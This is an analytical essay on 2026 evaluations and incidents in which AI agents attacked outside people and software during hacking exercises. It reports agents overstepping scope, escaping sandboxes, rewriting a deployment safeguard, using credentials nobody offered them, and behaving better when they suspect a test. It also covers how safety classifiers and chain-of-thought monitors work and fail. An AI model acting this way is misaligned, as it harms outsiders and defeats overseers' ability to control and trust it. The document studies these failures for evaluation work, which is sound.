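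One possible reason is that a question about harm is a leading question. Most of the models said the attack would harm a real person, however many edits the summary contained. Because their answers didn't change with the evidence, they reveal little about what the models had concluded during the task. Mythos 5's answers did change as AISI added information, so its inconsistency is harder to dismiss as a habit of giving the safe reply.

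AISI suggests that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Harm may never come up in a model's reasoning while it is trying to get a flag, whereas a direct question about harm makes the model consider it. In that case, the model would be failing to apply what it learned in training, rather than holding two settled views that conflict.

A further experiment could test this by leaving the question and answer in the context and letting the model continue. If the attacks mostly stopped, inattention would be a good explanation. There is some reason to doubt that they would. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 in its own incident, the model usually withdrew an admission of risk if challenged and rarely changed its plan.

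In either case, an evaluator can't establish that an agent is safe by asking it what it ought to do. All six models could give the right answer when asked about an attack, but they often continued it anyway.

### How far to trust an edited run

Anthropic considers resampling sensitive to details of the method, and some of those details affect how the results above should be read.

A model may ignore an edit because it doesn't fit the surrounding reasoning. *Thought Branches* compared sentences people wrote into a model's reasoning with replacements the model generated itself. The human-written sentences barely changed rates of blackmail and whistleblowing, and models often ignored or quickly overrode them. The model's own replacements had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. So the information in an edit may matter even if the edit has no effect.

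This is less of a problem for Anthropic's main result on Mythos 5. The researchers altered tool outputs, which normally come from outside the model, and the change clearly registered, because the model wrote about it much more often. Handwritten sentences in the research model's reasoning could also work, since one of them stopped it every time. The concern applies more to small effects and to edits with no evidence that the model registered them.

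The unedited part of the transcript can affect the result as much as the edit does. All these experiments begin after the model has left its intended task, and a model may continue misbehaving partly because its history is full of misbehaviour. The rates apply only to runs that have already gone wrong, so they don't measure how often that happens.

Differences between graders add another uncertainty. In Anthropic's realism experiment, the grader recorded Mythos 5 acting outside the sandbox in about 45% of five-turn runs from action 67. In Anthropic's comparison with other models, the grader recorded it proceeding in about 77% of single turns from the same point. Five turns should give the model more opportunities to act than one, so the two graders evidently used different criteria. Comparisons within either experiment are more reliable than comparisons between them.

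The simulated tool outputs may also be wrong or unconvincing. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis because the model noticed the simulation too often for the researchers to trust the results.

If the original test ran in a contained environment, evaluators don't have to invent tool outputs. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a method for diagnosing failed agent runs. The method resets the environment to its exact state before a chosen step, replaces the agent's action there and lets the agent continue with real tools. It repeats this several times and measures how often the agent then completes the task. Anthropic and AISI could not have fully replayed their incidents this way, because the agents had acted on websites, accounts and people that evaluators cannot reset.

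## Repeating the behaviour in simulation when models suspect a test

Edited transcripts can't show how often agents go wrong in the first place. To find out, evaluators need to start earlier and run many different situations to the end. They can't do this on the real internet, because an agent that behaved as Claude Mythos 5 did in July would attack real people again, so they build simulations in which another AI model generates everything the agent sees.

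An agent may notice that a rebuilt incident is simulated. In several of the 2026 incidents, models wrongly wrote that real systems were simulated. In a rebuilt incident, a model that writes this is right, and its behaviour may be a poor guide to what it would do where people can be hurt.

### AISI's 100 scenarios

AISI and Anthropic both use versions of Petri, an open-source tool for testing how models behave. One model, the auditor, receives a written scenario and simulates the environment of the agent being tested. It writes the outputs of the agent's commands, the web pages the agent visits and the replies from people the agent contacts. If the auditor makes a mistake, it can return to an earlier point and try again. Other language models grade the transcripts.

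AISI used this method to check whether its July incident was a one-off. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, researchers ran eight models through 100 scenarios that a language model had written from their guidance. In each scenario, the agent has a difficult hacking challenge with a named target and seems to have internet access by accident. It starts with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which failed.

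Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, reproduce five of these starting points. In one, the agent must read a file on a machine that accepts only digitally signed updates, and the summary records more than 2,000 failed attempts to get past the signature check. The instructions list two permitted subnetworks and a few exclusions, but don't mention the public internet. None of the next steps suggested in these summaries included attacking outside software.

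The researchers switched off the cyber classifiers, let each simulation last up to 200 turns and recorded how far the agent got through five stages. The stages were investigating an outsider, such as the maintainer of a public software project, developing malicious code, creating a fake identity, trying to influence a human reviewer and trying to deliver the code. The first two stages affect nobody outside the exercise. Every model except Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes developed and tested an attack, and six of the eight sometimes tried to deliver one.

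| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
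| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Mythos 5's 60% attack rate makes it very unlikely that the July attack was a fluke. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, at the bottom of the table, both had rates of zero, but Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be wrong or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that it would not work. A more skilful model with GPT-5.5's attitude might attack often, and AISI thinks this may partly explain why rates rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra.

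Opus 4.8's rate is probably an underestimate, because in 153 of its 200 runs its reasoning was so long that it filled its context, the maximum amount of text it can handle. It had created a fake identity in 27% of runs, and some of those attacks might have gone further with more context.

Opus 5.5's true attack rate could also be above zero, even though it made no attacks in 300 runs. If the runs were independent, the rule of three would put the rate below about 1%. But AISI ran each scenario three times with this model, and repeated runs of one scenario tend to end the same way. If they always did, the 300 runs would be only as informative as 100, and the upper limit would be about 3%.

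### Two suspicions with opposite effects

An agent may suspect that its surroundings are simulated, or that someone is testing its alignment. AISI measured these suspicions separately because an agent that thinks nobody real is involved may attack more than it would in a real case, while one that thinks someone is checking its behaviour may attack less. In the blackmail experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far less often when it concluded that it was in a test.

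Some suspicion of simulation is reasonable in a hacking exercise, because real exercises contain simulated parts. In more than half of their runs, most of the models considered whether services such as GitHub were simulated. All except GPT-6 Astra said more often that the services were real than that they were simulated, and many transcripts contained both statements.

The evaluators have a bigger problem if the agent decides that someone is making up its tool outputs. GPT-6 Astra stated this in 89% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24%, and each of the other models in less than 10%.

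Mythos 5 rarely suspected an alignment test, raising the possibility in only 2% of runs. Later Claude models raised it much more often.

With each new OpenAI model, both suspicion of simulation and the attack rate rose. In the Claude models released after Mythos 5, suspicion of an alignment test rose while the attack rate fell. Both patterns are consistent with awareness causing the changes in attack rate. However, the models' skill and training also changed between releases, and a comparison of eight models can't separate these causes.

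### GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than its predecessors

The first results for GPT-6 Astra came from an early version of AISI's test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports that the model attacked outsiders in 60 of 499 simulated challenges, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

Astra had often noticed flaws in that version, so AISI improved the simulation and published new results on 28 September. Souly and colleagues found that Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, which they tested on fewer scenarios. AISI's October figures of 32% and 7% are close enough to the September ones that chance could explain the difference.

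Astra's attack rate rose in a more convincing simulation, which suggests that it did not attack mainly because it recognised the simulation. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers changed several things at once, the two versions may have counted attacks differently, and Astra still usually stated that its tool results were fabricated.

In some runs, Astra made harmless contributions to a project before submitting a malicious one, or used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Other runs ended while Astra was still failing a simulated test meant to keep out bots, so longer runs might have produced a higher rate.

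The researchers studied the model's reasoning more closely in the ten scenarios that had most often led it to attack in early testing. They also tested a version of the instructions with an extra line, which ruled out everything that the stated scope did not list. Attempts to deliver malicious code fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Unclear scope therefore explains most of the attacks in these scenarios, but the model still sometimes attacked when given a plain rule. With so few runs, the true attack rate under that rule could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%.

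In 82% of the runs in these ten scenarios, Astra asked the operator for permission to take a specific action, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The software answered each of Astra's requests with the same automatic reply: "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement." Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after writing that the message was automated.

Astra was right to ask, but it didn't get a proper answer. The reply it got is common in agent testing, but it sounds like a manager leaving the decision to an employee. A better reply would say that nobody was available and that anything needing approval was still forbidden. If Astra then stopped, the original wording would largely explain why it had gone ahead before.

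Astra's remarks about the simulation were partly accurate. It found a bug in a simulated web page, but it also wrote that a 64-character code had 63 characters and was probably fake. It sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. It often wrote that it should treat the effects of its actions as real, but it didn't always do so.

OpenAI viewed Astra more favourably. In one of its own tests, agents were given extremely hard hacking tasks but could steal the flag from a neighbouring service instead of solving them. OpenAI found that Sol mounted a substantial attack on that service in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. But in AISI's test, Astra was worse than Sol by a factor of almost five.

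The AI news site Transformer reported concern that Astra might be behaving well only to pass OpenAI's tests. This could reconcile the two results, since an agent might leave the neighbouring service alone because it suspects a trap, but go ahead when it thinks a software maintainer is fictional. However, OpenAI reports that Sol attacked even though it had reasoned about how the trap was built, while Astra's reasoning about the test was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible. Judging by what the models wrote, recognising the trap doesn't fully explain the results.

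### Anthropic's replications

Anthropic built three kinds of simulation. In the first, a misconfigured hacking task had no solution within its stated scope, and researchers counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action. The second tested whether agents doing ordinary technical work would try to escape a sandbox when they couldn't finish the work inside it.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking task | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
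|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in the hacking task, but somewhat worse than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. This suggests that Mythos 5 was unusually bad rather than that each new model attacks less. The sandbox results look more like steady improvement. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst model there too, although its own figures show Sonnet 4.6 doing worse.

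The third simulation was a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, with easy exploits so that skill would matter less. None of the production models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to be more willing to cheat for reward attacked in 38% of runs. This supports Anthropic's view that rewarding cheating during training can lead to more serious misbehaviour.

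The same models had very different rates of harmful behaviour in Anthropic's hacking task and AISI's 100 scenarios. Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 33% of Anthropic's runs but tried to deliver malicious code in only 0.3% of AISI's. Definitions explain part of the gap, since Anthropic counted a fake identity as severe and AISI's figure covers only the last stage of an attack. Anthropic's auditor was also trying to draw out bad behaviour. Both organisations found that Mythos 5 was much worse than its successors, and that comparison is more reliable than the absolute rates.

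In every run with severe harm, the model had written that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors. Since no model caused severe harm without such a statement, the rate of harm is a product of two factors:

P(harm) = P(model calls something fake) × P(harm, given that it does)

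Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded that they were in a simulation less often than Mythos 5 did, and behaved better when they reached that conclusion. The better behaviour is more reassuring, because it would still protect people if a model mistook a real environment for a simulation. It is harder to judge whether reaching that conclusion less often is an improvement, because the models really were in a simulation.

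### Better training or better detection of tests?

Anthropic thinks that changes in training explain much of the improvement. Its best evidence is an experiment that started from a single partly trained version of Mythos 5. One copy became the released model. The other received more alignment training, including tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, where the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. Researchers then graded both copies for biased reasoning in simulated scenarios, from 1 (best) to 10. The released model averaged about 4.1 and the other copy about 2.8, compared with about 5.2 for the version they started from.

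Anthropic had tried some of this training before it released Mythos 5. It made versions with and without the early alignment tasks, and chose the one without because employees found it much more usable and tests showed only a small loss of alignment. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving the tasks out was a mistake.

AISI's investigation is more cautious. Its researchers can't confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment, because the newer Claude models also suspected an alignment test far more often. The newer models were also much more likely to identify the purpose of the exercise correctly when asked an open-ended question about it.

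To see how serious this problem could be, suppose two models would each attack in 40% of runs when they don't suspect an alignment test, and never when they do.

| | Suspects an alignment test | Attacks in the test | Attacks where nothing resembles a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 5% of runs | 38% | 40% |
| Newer model | 90% of runs | 4% | 40% |

The measured attack rate falls by almost 90%, although the newer model is just as dangerous when it thinks nobody is checking. Evaluators could count only the runs in which the model doesn't suspect a test. In 100 runs, the newer model would have ten such runs and attack in four of them, giving the correct rate of 40%. But ten runs are too few for a precise estimate, and the method works only if the model always writes down its suspicions. If it wrote them down in only half of the other 90 runs, 55 runs would appear free of suspicion. Four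 attacks in 55 runs is about 7%, so the evaluators would wrongly conclude that the improvement was real.

Anthropic's training experiment is the best available evidence on this question because the two copies had the same history until they split. It is good evidence that alignment training reduces biased reasoning in simulations, but it doesn't show why. Training on deliberately impossible tasks could make a model more willing to give up, but it could also teach the model what an alignment test looks like. Researchers could partly separate these effects by comparing how often the two copies suspect a test. If the better-behaved copy did so no more often, awareness of being tested would be a less likely explanation.

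### Suspicions that a model does not write down

Evaluators usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by having a language model search the chain of thought for signs of it. AISI distinguishes between raising a possibility and accepting it, because a model that briefly considers whether GitHub is simulated may later conclude that it is real. AISI's tools sometimes missed Astra's remarks when they read whole transcripts, because its reasoning differed from that of earlier models, so the researchers began checking each message separately.

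Researchers can also ask the model what it thinks a test is for. Mythos 5 mentioned suspecting an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but when researchers asked about the exercise's purpose, it said in 45% of its answers that it was at least partly a test of alignment. The 2% may leave out suspicions that the model didn't mention, and the 45% may include answers it worked out only because someone asked. The share of runs in which it actually suspected a test during the task could be anywhere between the two figures, or outside that range if its answers were unreliable.

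It also matters whether a suspicion affected the model's behaviour. OpenAI separately counts cases of "oversight gaming", in which a model's reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored seems to lead to its behaviour. This count is more useful than one of every passing remark, but it still depends on a language model's reading of the chain of thought. OpenAI acknowledges that such a reading doesn't establish what caused the behaviour.

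The testing organisation Apollo Research, whose results appear in the system card, found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting and 41.1% at the next highest. Because this awareness was so common and the time for testing was short, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

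Even these high rates may understate how often models suspect a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra can also do harder tasks without written reasoning. If future models write less about being tested, evaluators won't know from the text alone whether the models suspect tests less often or just mention their suspicions less.

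A model's behaviour can reveal that it suspects a test even when it doesn't say so. Evaluators could run the same scenario with more and fewer signs of a test, much as researchers do with edited transcripts. If the attack rate changed while the written reasoning stayed the same, the model would probably be responding to something it hadn't mentioned. This requires many runs, and the versions can't differ in any other way that might affect the decision to attack.

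### Making simulations harder to recognise

AISI made mostly practical improvements to its simulation. A language model can't reliably calculate a file's digital fingerprint without tools, so the researchers gave the auditor tools for this. They also told it to watch for mistakes it had made before, and to rewrite an output when the agent pointed out an error. More turns gave it more chances to make these corrections.

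Going back to repair an error removes the cause of the agent's suspicion only if that error was the cause. If the suspicion came from something else, going back may only remove the written suspicion from the final transcript. Researchers should therefore also count the suspicions in the discarded parts of each run.

Some clues are harder to remove. Anthropic points out that a language model writes the messages from simulated people, so the messages may read like model output. If they do, the agent has good grounds to call the situation fake, and its later behaviour is less worrying.

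Another approach starts from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, kept the earlier conversation and had a new model produce the final turn. A language model simulated the tools and could run code in a copy of the original workspace. OpenAI then showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of one real and one simulated ending and asked it to pick the real one. It mistook Astra's simulated ending for the real one 42.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

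Astra's reasoning contained signs of test awareness in 9.6% of these simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. If the judge is less suspicious than the tested model, the simulation may look more convincing than it is.

Awareness of being tested doesn't seem to explain Astra's better results in this simulation. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol across all the tasks, and about 57% fewer in tasks where neither model mentioned being tested. Awareness that the models didn't mention could still account for some of the difference. The method must start from records of real work, so it is less suited to rare situations such as a hacking exercise with a broken prompt and an accidental internet connection.

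### When the model is right that nobody is real

AISI recommends that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says it is in a simulation. In the 2026 incidents, models said that real people and systems were simulated, sometimes for bad reasons. Models also occasionally suspect a test when they are doing ordinary jobs, and the rate in OpenAI's real coding work was 0.76%. A model's statement that its target is simulated is therefore weak evidence that it is.

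A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that no number of simulated runs can distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one. The harmless model attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, while the dangerous one could also attack in a real situation and call it a simulation. Both could attack in 60% of simulated runs and give the same explanation.

This objection is right that the simulated rate alone can't predict real harm. Evaluators also need to know how often the model mistakes real surroundings for simulated ones. Suppose a model attacks in half of the runs in which it calls its surroundings fake, and never otherwise. If it made this mistake in 1% of comparable real runs, it would attack in 0.5% of them, but an error rate of 40% would mean attacks in 20%. Nobody has a good estimate of the error rate for hacking tasks, but it is probably much higher than in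 office coding, because hacking exercises are full of simulated parts.

AISI also argues that attacking outsiders breaks the scope of the exercise whether or not they are real. This argument is most convincing for the four runs in which Astra attacked despite the added line about scope. It is weaker where the instructions never mentioned the internet, because a model that believes everything is part of the exercise might reasonably think everything is allowed.

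The recommendation is sound if "important evidence" means a reason to investigate and contain the model. AISI doesn't claim that its simulated rates predict real ones. Mythos 5 illustrates why evaluators should take such behaviour seriously. It attacked targets in simulations while saying they were fake, and it had already said the same about a real maintainer. For a model with no such record, the next step would be to measure how often it mistakes real systems for simulated ones, for example by showing it genuine and invented tool outputs from similar tasks and asking it to tell them apart.

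## How results are reported and what they imply for ordinary use

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released a short safety overview of GPT-6 Astra alongside the full system card. In the overview, OpenAI described the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In the system card, it also reported that Astra had attacked outsiders in some of AISI's simulated hacking challenges. The overview was accurate about OpenAI's own tests but did not mention AISI's result.

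### Four kinds of report

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. It lets readers compare the model with the previous one on the same tests, but the company selling the model chooses the tests and writes the summary. Cards also change after release. OpenAI revised Astra's card on three dates in September, and one revision added a warning that finding no failures in a test doesn't show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

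Incident reports describe real events, which makes them more convincing than simulations. But organisations write them only when something has gone wrong, so the reports can't show how often that happens. Technical papers give methods and sample sizes in enough detail for critics to find mistakes, though newer models have often replaced the ones they describe. Journalists sometimes find out what the organisations left out, such as the confusion between Irregular and the labs over internet access, but they have to simplify the story to fit a headline.

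It helps to read more than one kind of report. Anthropic's system cards had already described milder forms of the behaviour later seen in the company's incidents. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 had called price-fixing unethical and then talked itself into it, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer for users' credentials. A careful reader could have learned of the tendency from the cards, but not that it would lead to attacks on real companies.

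### Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic began searching its transcripts on 23 July and published its first account a week later. In that account, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It wrote that the false statement in its prompts had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were simulated. It was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, its most recent, had stopped on recognising a real company.

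Anthropic changed its explanation in two steps. On 31 August, it described the incidents as a failure of operational security and evidence of two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It said then only that the models "may have" distorted the evidence. On 9 September, after further experiments, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their conduct reckless. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

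The comfort from the research model also shrank, because reruns suggested that its decision to stop may have been luck.

Much of the evidence against the July explanation was already in the July report. Anthropic had quoted Mythos 5's remark that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and had written that the lengths the model went to fell short of ideal behaviour whatever it believed. But Anthropic had no test of whether the stated belief explained the actions until the reruns and follow-up questions.

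Anthropic says it was in a hurry to disclose the incidents, which is a reasonable excuse for an incomplete analysis. Waiting until September would have delayed telling other developers about a fault that might affect them too. But Anthropic could have published quickly without deciding what the models believed. Five days after Anthropic's first account, AISI published an account of its own incident and left that question open.

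The description of what the agents did held up much better than the explanation of why they did it. Anthropic later corrected a few details and added a fourth incident, but its July account of the attacks changed little. In an early incident report, the log of actions therefore deserves more trust than any claim about what the model thought. The September account could change too, and its claim that the incidents show no new kind of misalignment is a judgement by the company that trained the models.

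### AISI's caveats and the headlines

AISI asked readers to interpret its incident "with caution and nuance". It had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions, and it accepted that its own design choices had partly enabled them. It also stressed that no model had escaped its sandbox, since AISI had deliberately allowed internet access.

Headlines about AISI's incident were mostly consistent with that distinction. Axios accurately described models "hacking during testing". Obsolete's headline, which said that AISI "Also Lost Control", is harsher but defensible, because AISI controlled the sandbox's boundaries but not what the agents did through the open connection.

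The impression of an escape came more from coverage of other incidents in the same weeks. OpenAI's agents had broken out, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warned that labs could no longer guarantee that agents wouldn't "swarm and escape their testing environments". The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* attributed to METR the claim that Anthropic's agents had also "escaped sandboxes", but those agents had used a connection that someone left open. Anyone who skimmed these stories could easily assume that AISI's agents had escaped too.

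Calling the incident an "escape" would imply a skill that AISI's agents did not show, and it would leave out the deception that made the incident serious.

Loaded words can also make an agent's motives sound worse than they were. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* covered a case in which the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a stranger's machine and read someone's personal information. The incident was serious, but "rogue" fits the model poorly because it had tried to abort its task eight times before its run ended.

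Official wording can also mislead, by making an incident sound more contained than it was. AISI wrote that the incident occurred "in a controlled evaluation, not in ordinary use", although the agents were sending files to members of the public at the time.

### Would safeguards have stopped the attacks?

Nearly every organisation involved has said that its test conditions were unlike ordinary use. OpenAI, for example, wrote that the AISI and Irregular tests used reduced safeguards that "did not reflect ordinary deployment". These claims are credible because released models have safeguards that the testers had switched off, and most users never ask an agent to attack anything.

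Anthropic checked the first reason by running its safeguards over the transcripts of the first three incidents. The cyber classifiers on its newer public models would have blocked all three. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the prompts openly described a hacking exercise. Anthropic then scored the agents' actions without the prompts, and each classifier still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript. One flagged turn is enough to end a session. If each turn had an independent 40% chance of being flagged, an agent would complete ten turns without a flag only about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). These runs had more than a thousand actions each.

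Anthropic also tested auto mode, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code that checks proposed actions and denies dangerous ones. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The research model's run looked much like an ordinary hacking exercise, and Anthropic had instructed auto mode not to block those. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after a denial, while Mythos 5 often tried simple variations and was denied again. Another Anthropic monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's own reasoning misled it.

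These checks are strong evidence that a member of the public could not easily repeat the attacks through Anthropic's products. They are weaker evidence about agents that overstep during other kinds of work. The cyber classifiers evidently detect hacking rather than a lack of permission, because they flagged many turns while the attacks were still authorised, before the agents had reached the internet. An agent that finds a colleague's password in a file and uses it to read their messages might do nothing that looks like hacking.

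The second reason, that few users ask for attacks, also has limits. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its incidents is unlikely when nobody has told the model to attack. But its sandbox simulations used ordinary technical work, and Anthropic concluded from them that the behaviour "is not unique to cyber settings". Those tasks were impossible to finish inside the sandbox, which is unusual, but missing permissions and broken servers are common in office work.

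### Who counts as an ordinary user

AISI warns that harm may come from capable agents in "an internal research or privileged-access setting", as well as from people who misuse public models. Such settings already exist. Anthropic says some early-access partners use models with reduced cyber safeguards for defensive work, and that partners with access to Mythos 5 run it without those safeguards. OpenAI lets approved security teams use some of its models with fewer refusals.

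Developers' own employees may also run agents with weaker protections. In August, Anthropic said it was building controls to stop staff from accidentally running agents with fewer protections than its new rules required. OpenAI now monitors all internal work in which Astra uses tools, under a rule it introduced after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

For these users, the claim that safeguards were off in the test is much less reassuring, because some or all of those safeguards may also be off in their work. Their risk depends more on how inclined the model itself is to take unauthorised actions, which a filter doesn't change.

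The claim about ordinary use is therefore sound for someone with a public chatbot account, but it is a poor guide for a security company with special access. The claim would be more useful if the organisations that make it said which users they mean.

### GPT-6 Astra on workplace tasks

OpenAI's system card has more direct evidence about office work. OpenAI put its models in realistic applications for messaging, email, web browsing, project management and sales, and measured how often they caused an outcome the user would not have wanted. It deliberately made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. It ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which sets out when the agent should stop and ask for approval and is on by default for users.

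| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Getting round a restriction | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

OpenAI doesn't say how many runs each percentage is based on. The rate of unauthorised transactions is higher than the overall rate, so each category must have its own set of tasks. Sol's 0.2% in the last row implies at least about 400 runs in that category, since one case in fewer runs would round to a higher figure. Without the run counts, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much chance contributed to a small difference. The policy clearly helped Sol, but Astra's drop from 3.4% to 3.0% could be mostly due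 to chance.

Even with the policy, Astra caused an unwanted outcome in about one run in 33. The tasks were adversarial, so the rate should be lower in an ordinary office. But no task included an instruction to attack, and the agent could have completed every task safely.

OpenAI gives counts for its simulation of employees' coding tasks. Out of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags and Sol received 73 for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, or worse. That is about one flag per 1,600 tasks for Astra and one per 740 for Sol. If the flags were independent, a 95% interval for the reduction from Sol to Astra would run from about 30% to 70%, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

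In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to find out why people were getting duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read workplace chat messages on Slack as if it were that service. In another, a safeguard allowed deployments only from the main version of the code, and Astra rewrote the deployment script to make an exception for itself. Nobody had asked for an attack in either case. Both cases resemble the hacking incidents on a much smaller scale. In those incidents, agents also used credentials that nobody had offered them and worked around obstacles to finish a task.

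OpenAI thinks this behaviour comes from eagerness to finish and from assuming that anything not plainly forbidden is allowed. Opus 4.7 made much the same assumption when it attacked a real company. The simulated rate is low, but at that rate a large company that gave Astra 100,000 comparable tasks a week would get about 60 such flags.

Agents also seem more likely to go out of scope the longer they work. In September, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and handle one task after another. In one test, the limits changed between tasks without the user saying so. Dots went moderately out of scope in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten, for example by carrying information between unrelated tasks. OpenAI found no severe violations. In a separate test where permissions or scope changed partway through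 a task, dots behaved properly in 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 in which the permission changed explicitly. These results fit the experiments on instructions, in which clear limits also worked better than implied ones.

### What outside reviewers add

Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within the exercise's scope. It has since added one and is working on tests with thousands of turns and several agents.

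An outside evaluation before release didn't provide a warning either. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5 in June, mainly with capability tests that included 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR noticed that the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions, but capability tests can easily miss a model's readiness to publish malware.

METR's investigation at OpenAI shows what reviewers can add after an incident. METR and OpenAI gave different explanations of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. METR also pointed out gaps in the transcripts it received, and OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied a broader set. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the outside analysis was 91 pages long and OpenAI's report was 37.

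METR took no payment for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. A LessWrong commenter argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could refuse access next time if it disliked the result. METR partly concedes this, writing that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions.

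The criticism is fair about the pressure on METR but overstated about the result. METR stands by its conclusions, publicly contradicted OpenAI's first explanation, and said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to those conclusions beyond what the report noted. However, OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. METR did not examine the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation, or its planned repairs, so its report provides no assurance about any of them.

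The terms vary from one review to the next, so readers learn little from the label "reviewed by METR" unless they know the terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's own document. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it. METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covered AI speeding up research, not the incidents. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR was free to report that it had done so.

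METR's agreement with Anthropic covers all four incidents. It includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, allows employees to share confidential information and can run beyond the first eight weeks. Preparing for the arrangement uncovered the fourth incident. AISI also planned a METR review and was still settling its scope in August. Anyone relying on Anthropic's or AISI's account should check for METR's findings first.

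### What a report needs to state

The table lists what readers need to interpret a report of unauthorised actions and applies the list to Anthropic's assessment of 9 September.

| What a report needs to state | Anthropic's September assessment |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and in how many runs | Present. Four models and seven runs, though one model is an unnamed research model. |
| What the agent was told, including any limits | Mostly present. Anthropic describes all the prompts but has released only one transcript. |
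| What the agent could reach, and which safeguards were on | Present. |
| Whether the task had a permitted solution | Partly present. Two targets had become unreachable, and Anthropic is unsure what the intended solution was for Mythos 5. It doesn't say whether Opus 4.7's task was solvable. |
| How many comparable runs had no unauthorised action | Missing. Anthropic gives the number of transcripts it searched, but not how many runs had an open connection. |
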